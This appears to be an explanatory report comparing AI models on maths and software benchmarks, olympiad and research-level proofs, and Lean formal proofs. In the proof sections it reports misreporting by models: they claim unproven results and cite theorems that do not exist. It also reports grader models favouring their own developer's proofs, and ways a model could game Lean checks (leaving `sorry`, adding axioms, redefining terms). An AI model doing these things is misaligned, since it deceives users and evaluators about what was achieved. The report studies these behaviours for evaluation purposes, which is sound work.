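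A six-point gap corresponds to a score difference of at most 12 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and at most about 30 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. Fable's three-point lead over Astra in software corresponds to at most 6 percentage points on the shallower slope and 16 on the steeper one. The differences are largest near a score of 50%.

Whether these gaps could be due to chance depends on how uncertain the estimates are. For the strongest models, the 90% interval on the general index extends about three points either way. The domain indices rest on fewer benchmarks, so their intervals are probably wider. If two estimates are each uncertain by three points and their errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. With four points each, it is 5.7, and with five points each, it is 7.1. Astra's six-point gap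 between maths and software is larger than the first two figures but smaller than the third. Fable's three-point lead in software is smaller than all three, but this test is a bit too strict for that lead, because errors in the difficulty of a shared benchmark affect both models in the same direction and partly cancel.

The general index, by contrast, does separate some developers clearly. These are Epoch AI's values for models released in June and July 2026:

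| Model | Developer | General index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 154.1 | 152.7 to 156.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 |

The top three models are indistinguishable. All three are clearly ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and GLM-5.2, part of a series of open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run). Kimi K3's interval just overlaps with the leaders' intervals.

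GLM-5.2 is about nine points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. If Sol is as good at software as that index suggests, GLM-5.2 would need a software advantage of about nine points to match it there, compared with Astra's six-point gap between fields. Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models may optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the true gap is larger.

Google has since caught up with Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put both Gemini 4 Argon and Fable at 166, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their values for Fable and Astra are two and three points higher than Lee's, respectively. Epoch AI fits all models together, so new results can change a model's index even if its own scores stay the same. Comparisons between indices from different months are therefore unreliable when the gap is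 only a few points.

### Evidence from outside the index

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best for software engineering to date, which conflicts with its place on Epoch AI's software index. Both could be reasonable interpretations of different tests. For instance, Astra led Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 in one set of runs but trailed it on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

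The newest comparison is closer to Epoch AI's result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 very hard professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but they still call GPT-6.2 Astra "bad" at software engineering. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has only about 19, and a model with either score would solve three or four of them. One or two tasks could therefore change the order within a field. GDPx also has no mathematics field, so it can support the claim that a model is weak at software but not that it is strong at maths.

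### A version with four abilities

Researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index in 2026 from one ability per model to four. In their version, the expected score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)}}$$

where θ holds the model's four abilities, *a* is how much each ability counts on that benchmark, *d* is the difficulty, and *g* is the score that random guessing would get. Since the abilities add up, a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. The method is Bayesian, which means that it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one.

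The fit does not know what the four abilities are. The researchers named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests |

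Maths and software fall under different abilities, but FrontierMath is grouped with chemistry and biology questions, and SWE-Bench Pro with other kinds of long task. This looks more like a split between answering hard questions and carrying out long pieces of work than between maths and software. It fits Epoch AI's second component fairly well, since the large positive weights are all on agent tasks. However, that component puts picture puzzles and hard maths on the same side, while the four-ability version separates them.

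This version also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, so it can compare models with people in each field. As of late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but only about level with a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities. By that measure, leading models in general were stronger on the ability that includes maths than on the one that includes software. However, the science questions mostly test broad recall, and the human results for agent tasks come from a handful of measurements.

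The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single one did. Part of the improvement probably comes from including people in the data. Most people find grid puzzles easy and GPQA very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both.

The axes are also rather fragile. Only 6% of the cells in the table are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of abilities. Getting a single set required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, the runs disagreed when the fit used three abilities instead of four.

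### Few benchmarks and an elastic scale

Epoch AI's maths and software indices use subsets of the benchmarks in its general index. A model currently gets a maths or software index if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

This minimum is getting harder to meet for the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which would be too high to count towards it. A score that high also gives only a very imprecise estimate of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 96% to 98% corresponds to about seven index points, while going from 48% to 50% corresponds to less than one.

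The scale can't show whether models are improving faster at maths or at software. Suppose that in one year the general index of the best model rises by 10 points, its score on a maths benchmark goes from 27% to 73%, and its score on a software benchmark goes from 38% to 62%. The maths score has risen more, but the general fit allows each model only one capability, so it accounts for the difference by giving the maths benchmark a slope of 0.2 and the software benchmark a slope of 0.1. When Epoch AI then refits capability on each field alone, both indices rise by exactly 10 points.

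Epoch AI also rescales the results to the general index's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which removes any remaining difference in pace between those two models. The rescaled results would still show a sudden jump in one field or a change in how one model family compares with the rest, such as Claude's shrinking gap in maths.

Epoch AI decides by hand which benchmarks count as maths and which as software, and a different choice could change a gap of a few points. Its online explorer lets users build an index from their own selection, which is a sensible check for buyers whose work resembles only some of the benchmarks. The maths benchmarks are a particular problem for anyone interested in proofs, because FrontierMath and the mock competition in Epoch AI's data both score only the final answer.

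## Written proofs compared with final answers

A model can get the right final answer from an argument that doesn't prove it. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the best US high-school students, asks which positive integers *k* make the expression

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n}{j}^{k}$$

a whole number for every positive integer *n*. Contestants have to prove their answer. A final-answer contest might instead ask for the sum of all such *k* up to 10.

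Suppose a model tries small cases. With *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even, so no odd *k* works. The model then tries *k* = 2 and *k* = 4 with *n* = 3 and *n* = 4, gets 5, 14, 41 and 362, and concludes that every even *k* works. Its answer is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30, which is correct. But it has checked only four cases, and the claim covers infinitely many. Proving that claim is most of the problem, so an olympiad grader would give the model very few marks, although a final-answer contest would give it full marks.

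Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the 2025 USAMO to 11 models, starting within hours of its release. Each model tried each of the six problems four times, and two experts with olympiad experience marked every attempt out of 7. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5. QwQ found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training methods that reward a clearly marked final answer.

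The best total on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires written proofs, was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, from the May version of DeepSeek-R1. Seven of the 11 models scored less than 5%. Leading models at the time matched top human entrants on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the short-answer contest through which students qualify for the USAMO. The models almost always claimed to have solved the USAMO problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

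USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, which explains some of the drop in scores but probably not all of it. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 200 proof problems, 52 of them at junior-high-school level. Only the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro proved at least half of those 52, although the test left out problems with obvious solutions. A cleaner test would use the same problems to mark both proofs and final answers. *IMProofBench* (2025) does this with 39 research-level problems, each of which needs a full proof and comes with sub-questions that have final answers.

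Finding out whether proofs rank models differently from final answers requires testing the same models on both, because low proof scores alone don't show that the order changes.

### The same models on both kinds of contest

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems are released. The table combines its results with those from the USAMO. The first column averages four short-answer contests. In Project Euler, models may write and run code to find a number. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), like the USAMO, requires proofs.

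| Model | Short answers (%) | Project Euler (%) | USAMO 2025 proofs (of 42) | IMO 2025 proofs (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 55.0 | | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4 | 47.5 | | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| o4-mini | | 43.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| o3 | | | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | | | 12.6 | 2.9 |

Three models have both a short-answer average and an IMO score. GPT-5 is first on both, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap second and third place, so ρ is 0.5. With only three models, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, -0.5 or -1. Project Euler and the IMO have four models in common, with a ρ of 0.2. GPT-5 again leads both, but Gemini goes from last on Project Euler to second on proofs, and Grok 4 goes from second to last. By comparison, Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 among three of the short-answer contests.

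The two proof contests also rank models differently, so the gap between proof and answer rankings may not mean that proof writing is a separate skill. Four models took both the USAMO and the IMO, and ρ between their two rankings is -0.2. DeepSeek-R1 was first of the four on one and last on the other. Its May version came out after the USAMO, so its training data may have included the problems. Petrov and colleagues couldn't separate the top four models statistically. With six problems per contest and so few models, a ρ of 0.2 or 0.5 between proofs and answers could be noise.

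Grok 4's drop is harder to dismiss. It matched GPT-5 on short answers, within the margin of error, but got less than a third of GPT-5's marks on proofs. Many of its first replies were extremely short and often contained only a final answer, which doesn't help a user who wants a proof. This may reflect how it presents its work more than a lack of mathematical ability.

The IMO scores also depend on how well a model can pick the best of its own proofs, which short-answer tests don't measure. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and the experts marked only the winner. One expert who looked at some of the raw proofs estimated that scores would probably have been below 10% without this selection.

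### Whether the grader can change the order

For an olympiad, experts write a marking scheme that gives partial credit for particular steps, and two of them mark each proof without knowing which model wrote it. This is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models do the marking. Petrov and colleagues tried this on their own USAMO proofs. They gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of good marking, and published the totals alongside the experts' totals. These are the resulting rankings of the 11 models:

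| Model used as grader | Top-ranked model | Place of the experts' top model | ρ with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 5 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 | o4-mini | 8 | 0.10 |
| o3-mini | QwQ | 9 | -0.04 |

Every grader scored the same proofs, so grading alone can reorder models. These correlations overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the experts gave the bottom seven models totals between 0.9 and 2.0, and the order within that group is mostly chance. But DeepSeek-R1, the experts' top model, fell several places under every model grader, and OpenAI's o1-pro went from 1.2 points with the experts to between 12.8 and 21.0 with the model graders.

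Some models showed favouritism when grading proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini gave 41.3% more points to proofs by OpenAI models, relative to the experts' marks, and ranked its own proofs first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured OpenAI's proofs, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. A buyer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that a grader always favours its own developer's work.

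Guo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their grader, and the same model came first with 59%, 22 points ahead of the best model from another developer. Self-preference may have widened Gemini's lead, but probably didn't create it. Their ranking agrees well with the experts' USAMO ranking on the six models that both studies tested (ρ = 0.89). They also had people check 240 of the grades, and found that the disagreements mostly came from Gemini being too strict.

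Those graders are now old, and researchers have since built better tests of grading. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced a set of 435 model-written proofs with expert marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in correct USAMO 2025 solutions, and compared 20 model graders with two experts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76, and no model agreed with the experts that well.

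Even the experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, and their marks differed by 1.09 points per proof (root mean square). If grading errors are independent, averaging two experts' marks leaves an error of about 0.55 points per proof, or 1.3 points over six problems. The difference between two models' totals is then uncertain by about 1.9 points out of 42. Grading errors could therefore reverse the order of two models that are a point or two apart, but would very rarely do so for models nine points apart. This calculation leaves out any bias the graders share, which averaging doesn't remove. Messy proofs by real models may also be harder to mark than correct solutions with planted errors.

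A panel of graders can reduce random error, but the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring a unanimous verdict let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote but rejected more good ones. The best cheap graders matched the most advanced ones on pass-or-fail marks at 1 to 10% of the cost. The best grader varied across samples and benchmarks, so a result that depends on one particular grader is rather fragile.

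### The 2026 olympiads and saturation

By spring 2026, the models had become much better. On MathArena's leaderboard for the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored about 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The gaps between successive models, about 9 and 11 points out of 42, are too large to come from random differences between expert graders. However, the graders could share a bias, since MathArena used a jury of language models as well as human experts.

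MathArena ran two short-answer contests that February, AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that the platform has since retired both, together with its proof contests, because of saturation and possible contamination (problems leaking into training data). Saturated contests can't show a 48-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude, so the proofs probably separated these models much better. The gap was hard to predict from Epoch AI's maths index, which put Opus 4.6 within a point of its general level. Still, the gap may reflect a general lead for GPT-5.4 that the easier tests were too saturated to show.

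The 2026 IMO, a few months later, was too easy for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that on the 2025 IMO, the best publicly available model on MathArena scored 38%, while experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six of the 2026 problems, both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in a harness called AutoFyn. A complete proof earned 7 points, and a proof missing an essential step earned none. Each proof was checked by a model that had not written it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks.

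Cline, which makes a coding agent, also gives GPT-5.6 Sol full marks in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Under AutoFyn's stricter marking, Sol scored 2.0 points higher in AutoFyn's agent than in OpenAI's, so it must have scored below full marks in OpenAI's. A difference that small on a six-problem paper doesn't justify choosing one of Sol and Fable over the other.

The contest still distinguishes between models below the top. Cline's other scores include 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 21 for GLM-5.2 and 16 for a small Qwen model. GLM-5.2's score is close to the 20.7 the model got in its maker's agent in the AutoFyn study, which is reassuring because the two groups tested and graded it separately. With AutoFyn's harness, however, GLM-5.2 reached 32.0, enough for a gold medal. So the ranking of weaker models depends a lot on the harness, as it does in software engineering. Changing the harness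 didn't help with Problem 3, though. In the AutoFyn study, all 18 runs by models below the frontier failed it, whether they used the maker's agent or AutoFyn.

Grading also matters near the medal cutoffs. Nvidia's Nemotron system officially entered the 2026 IMO, and the contest's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) compares their marks with those from two model-based evaluations, one of them by an independent jury. Both evaluations credited Nemotron's proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those proofs one point each. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points came from model graders, so a single overgenerous mark could have put it above the cutoff.

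### Research-level proofs

AI systems are further from perfect scores on research problems than on olympiad problems. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four AI systems attempted ten such problems in a single run, without human help. About 30 specialists refereed the anonymised proofs, with two or three on each, and rated them as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to check the fix.

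Counting the top two ratings as a pass, the editors' verdicts come out as follows:

| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven passes and ChatGPT four or five, with ranges because some verdicts were close. ProofCouncil might also have had a seventh pass if OpenAI's servers hadn't failed while it was working on Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved by itself.

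These results are good evidence of what public systems could prove in June 2026, but they don't rank models well because three of the four systems ran mainly on the same model. The table therefore mostly compares harnesses. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT failed, but its total cost was about 27 times as high. The fourth system, Momus, used another company's model, and its team reported technical faults that corrupted part of the run. Nature reported that the restriction to public models excluded Google's specialised Aletheia system and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

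First Proof allows a direct comparison of answers and proofs because four of its problems (1, 5, 7 and 8) are yes-or-no questions or ask for a proof or disproof. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro argued for the right answer on all four, so a final-answer test would have scored them equally. The referees passed three of ProofCouncil's four proofs and two of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's proof for Problem 5 cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would struggle to find. In Problem 8, both systems skipped the hardest step and cited papers that don't contain it.

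Referees repeatedly saw proofs that gave long, careful treatment to routine steps and very little to the difficult one. In the most blatant case, Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and the paper contains no such theorem.

MathArena's current benchmarks test for false claims of this sort without anyone having to grade a proof. BrokenArXiv prompts a model to prove a statement that a recent paper has refuted. The model gets no points for claiming a proof, one for changing the statement without saying so, two for admitting that it can't prove the statement, and three for pointing out that the statement is false. A companion benchmark, ArXivMath, consists of final-answer questions drawn from recent papers. The table averages the editions from August to October 2026.

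| Model | ArXivMath (%) | BrokenArXiv (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 42.5 | 48.7 |

The same model leads both, but ρ is only 0.4. Gemini and DeepSeek nearly tie at the bottom of BrokenArXiv, and ρ would be 0.7 if they changed places. Gemini is second on final answers, but either way it scores well below the 66.7% that a model would get on BrokenArXiv by declining to prove every statement. Two final-answer benchmarks agree much more closely. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, although their 28 models probably had a wider range of ability.

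Language models can avoid falsely claiming to have proved something. In 2025, almost every model claimed to have solved almost every USAMO problem. On the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly behind Gemini 4 Argon on final answers but far ahead of it on BrokenArXiv, and it also leads MathArena's benchmark of formal proofs.

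## Machine-checked proofs in Lean and other formal systems

Graders can disagree about written proofs, which is one reason to doubt rankings based on them. Lean checks proofs without a grader, but the model has to write them as code, so a ranking on formal proofs may partly measure programming skill.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the theorem about odd numbers and its proof look like this:

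```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The part before `by` states the theorem, and the part after it is the proof. The proof is a list of commands, called tactics, that act on the remaining goals. `induction` splits the theorem into two goals. The first is the case *n* = 0, where `simp` simplifies both sides to 0. The second is the case *k* + 1, assuming the case *k*, which the proof labels `ih`. The lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ`, from Lean's library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, splits the last odd number, 2*k* + 1, off the sum. `ih` then replaces the rest of the sum with *k*². The goal is now *k*² + (2*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)², and `ring` proves this by algebra.

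Lean's tactics produce an expression that is much longer than the written proof and spells out every inference. A small program, the kernel, checks that expression against the statement, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass.

Mathlib's `Finset.sum_range_succ'` differs in name from `Finset.sum_range_succ` by one apostrophe, but it splits off the first term of the sum instead of the last. If a proof uses it by mistake, the remaining sum no longer matches the induction hypothesis `ih`, and Lean stops with an error. Someone reading a written proof would quickly correct this slip.

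Evaluators give the model a theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. This placeholder lets an unfinished file compile, so evaluators have to reject any submission that still contains it. A model could also cheat by adding the theorem as an axiom or redefining one of its terms. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies the model's files into a fresh workspace, where a tool named Comparator confirms that the statement is unchanged, and then checks the proof with a second, independent kernel.

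Scoring Lean proofs still requires some human judgement. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a leaderboard of Lean proofs, used to reject any proof that relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code outside the kernel. The company later reversed this because its instructions had not forbidden the tactic, which changed the scores of seven models by one problem each. Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates a theorem into Lean, a model can get full marks for proving something else. These benchmarks therefore have experts review each statement.

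### Why the work resembles programming

Arnal and colleagues tested nine models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. They chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't cover directly, so a model has to build the missing definitions and lemmas before it can prove the target. In the 281 solutions by GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, 94% of the proof code was in these supporting parts.

Models almost always failed when they couldn't run Lean. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9% with tools but 2.6% when it had to write the whole proof in one reply. On a smaller panel of 72 problems, removing both tools that execute Lean code cut the number Sol solved from 43 or 44 to 4, and the number Gemini 3.7 Flash solved from between 36 and 38 to 1. Removing the Mathlib search tool made little difference because the models could still look through the files.

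Giving the models the textbook's proof made little difference either. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with the proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Arnal and colleagues think current models already know most of the mathematics. If so, most of the remaining difficulty is in turning the proof into a working formal development, which is much like building a software library.

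Proofs also fail partly because of programming errors. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, sorted about 56,000 failed attempts by 14 models. The largest category, at 14.4%, was tactics that failed, for example because a rewrite found nothing to rewrite. Invalid syntax made up 14.2%, and names that don't exist 7.7%. But 13.3% were proofs that left some goals unproved, which could reflect a gap in the mathematics.

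### Graduate-level problems

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems from qualifying exams and advanced textbooks. One problem is to prove that a finitely additive measure with a certain continuity property is countably additive. Each model received the problem in both English and Lean, along with tools for searching Mathlib and running Lean code, and had 40 turns to submit a proof.

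Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 18.0%, GPT-5 with 17.0%, Gemini 3 Flash with 15.0% and GPT-5.2 with 13.5%. Opus's lead of 30 problems is too large to be chance, but only ten problems separate second place from sixth, so chance could easily explain the order there. Programming skill does not seem to have decided the ranking, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI built for coding, scored 12.0%, about the same as the small GPT-5 Nano.

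Three of the FormalProofBench researchers work at Vals AI, whose ProofBench uses the same tools and turn limit on 100 private problems. Scores from different versions are not comparable, and no model appears in both sets of results, so only the ranking within each set is informative.

By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised theorem prover from Logical Intelligence, had solved all 100 problems in ProofBench v1.1. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5 had solved 99. A model with a 99% chance of solving each problem would solve all 100 more than a third of the time, so these eight systems are effectively tied. They differ much more in price, from $0.23 per problem for GPT-6.1 Sol to $9.35 for AlephProver.

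The benchmark still separates models further down the ranking. Kimi K3 scored 87%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83% and GLM-5.3 49%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February 2026, scored 26%.

### Proofs that models never submit

ProofBench gives credit only for proofs that a model submits within 40 turns. Many models use up their turns without submitting anything, even though the harness counts down the turns, warns repeatedly over the last ten, and allows only the submission tool on the final turn. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scored 16% because it almost never submits. Inkling, which scored zero, also rarely submits.

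Vals AI concludes that the bottom of the ranking largely reflects whether models stop in time and is weak evidence of their mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 would probably rank higher if the harness submitted the last proof Lean had accepted. The score is still accurate for DeepSeek V4 in the current harness, where a user would get few proofs.

Spending caps also limit some scores. AlephProver first ran with a cap of $75 and 90 minutes per problem and proved 99 of the 100. Logical Intelligence then asked for a cap of $500 and 24 hours, and AlephProver proved all 100. The extra problem, an exercise in algebraic geometry, cost $113 and took 69 minutes. Three more attempts at the original cap had failed, so the extra money probably made the difference. Vals AI ran every other system only once, at the settings its owner supplied, so some that proved 99 might also prove all 100 with a larger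 budget.

Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, scored 86% in its own harness, with web access that Vals AI couldn't turn off. It could also submit supporting lemmas separately, while the language models had to put everything in one proof. Epoch AI leaves Aristotle off its chart of ProofBench results. Aristotle's rank on the formalization leaderboard on Lean's website will tend to be too low, because that leaderboard typically drops any problem that a single query to Aristotle could solve.

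Budgets matter more on AutoformBench, where each model can spend up to $200 per problem. When a conversation outgrows a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the harness replaces the conversation with a summary and the model continues. The table shows the eight models that are also on ProofBench.

| Model | ProofBench (of 100) | AutoformBench, first context window (of 341) | AutoformBench, final (of 341) |
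|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 281 | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 200 | 211 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95 | 181 | 181 |
| Kimi K3 | 87 | 79 | 165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 176 | 201 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 106 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58 | 96 | 179 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 79 | 180 |

AutoformBench's rank correlation with ProofBench is 0.81 if runs stop at the first context window and 0.66 if they continue to the end. With only eight models, that difference could be noise, but some models change rank substantially. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from joint last to fifth because its low price lets it do far more work for $200. That matters to a buyer who cares about proofs per dollar, but one who wants the hardest theorem proved would look at Astra.

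Run-to-run variation is small by comparison. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on the 72-problem panel, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of the problems.

### Whether a lead carries over between sets of Lean problems

All nine models solved the same 129 AutoformBench tasks, and none solved another 59. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher scorer solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower scorer solved. Astra missed only one task that any other model solved. Arnal and colleagues also found little sign that models specialise in particular fields of mathematics. The tasks therefore seem to fall on a single scale of difficulty, which fits the idea of a general factor, at least for tasks of one type under one harness.

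Klingner and colleagues tested models on 50 Lean problems from each of two sets. miniF2F consists of self-contained competition problems. In miniCTX, each theorem depends on definitions and lemmas from earlier in the same file, as in real mathematical work. They gave each model 32 independent attempts at each theorem. In a separate test, called refinement, they showed the model its failed proof and Lean's error messages and let it try again, for up to 32 rounds.

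With refinement, Gemini 3.1 Pro led miniF2F with 92% and Claude Opus 4.7 led miniCTX with 86%. With independent attempts, Gemini led both sets. On miniCTX, Opus scored 22 points higher with refinement than with independent attempts, while Gemini scored 8 points lower. The change of leader therefore seems to depend as much on how well each model uses error messages as on the type of problem. The change is based on a single refinement run over 50 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points.

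The order below the top two changed more. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 came third and fourth on miniF2F but were about 20 points behind the leader on miniCTX. GPT-5.4 was in the middle on miniF2F and just behind the top two on miniCTX.

Specialised provers fell furthest between miniF2F and miniCTX. Leanstral and the larger Goedel-Prover V2 were above average on miniF2F with refinement, but on miniCTX, with independent attempts, the specialised provers were over 20 points behind the next-worst model. Klingner and colleagues suspect that these provers had overfitted to problems without surrounding context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Goedel-Prover, because all models got the same standard prompt and its developers had designed it for a different one. Still, a miniF2F score is not a reliable guide to how well a prover will work inside an existing library.

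### Written proofs against formal proofs

Very few models have comparable scores on both written and formal proofs. Three of the models that Klingner and colleagues tested also have MathArena results on the 2026 USAMO. The table ranks these three only against one another. The written-proof scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini come from MathArena, and AIgazine, a news site, reports that Qwen 3.5 scored below 50%.

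| Model | Written proofs, USAMO 2026 | Lean, miniF2F | Lean, miniCTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 (95%) | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (74%) | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 (under 50%) | 2 | 3 |

GPT-5.4 beat Gemini by about 21 points on written proofs, but Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on both sets of Lean problems. The rank correlation between the written and formal orders is -0.5 for miniF2F and 0.5 for miniCTX, but three models are too few for these values to be informative. The Claude results may show the same reversal. Opus 4.6 was far behind the other two models on the USAMO, while its successor, Opus 4.7, was one of the two best in Lean. However, Opus 4.7 might also have written better proofs than Opus 4.6.

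Different reasoning settings could explain some of the reversal. According to the website Enterprise DNA, MathArena ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Klingner and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, and GPT-5.4 used relatively few of them.

The order didn't reverse for three newer models. On the 2026 IMO, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were effectively tied, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On ProofBench, the formal test, Fable scored 95%, Sol 83% and Flash 56%.

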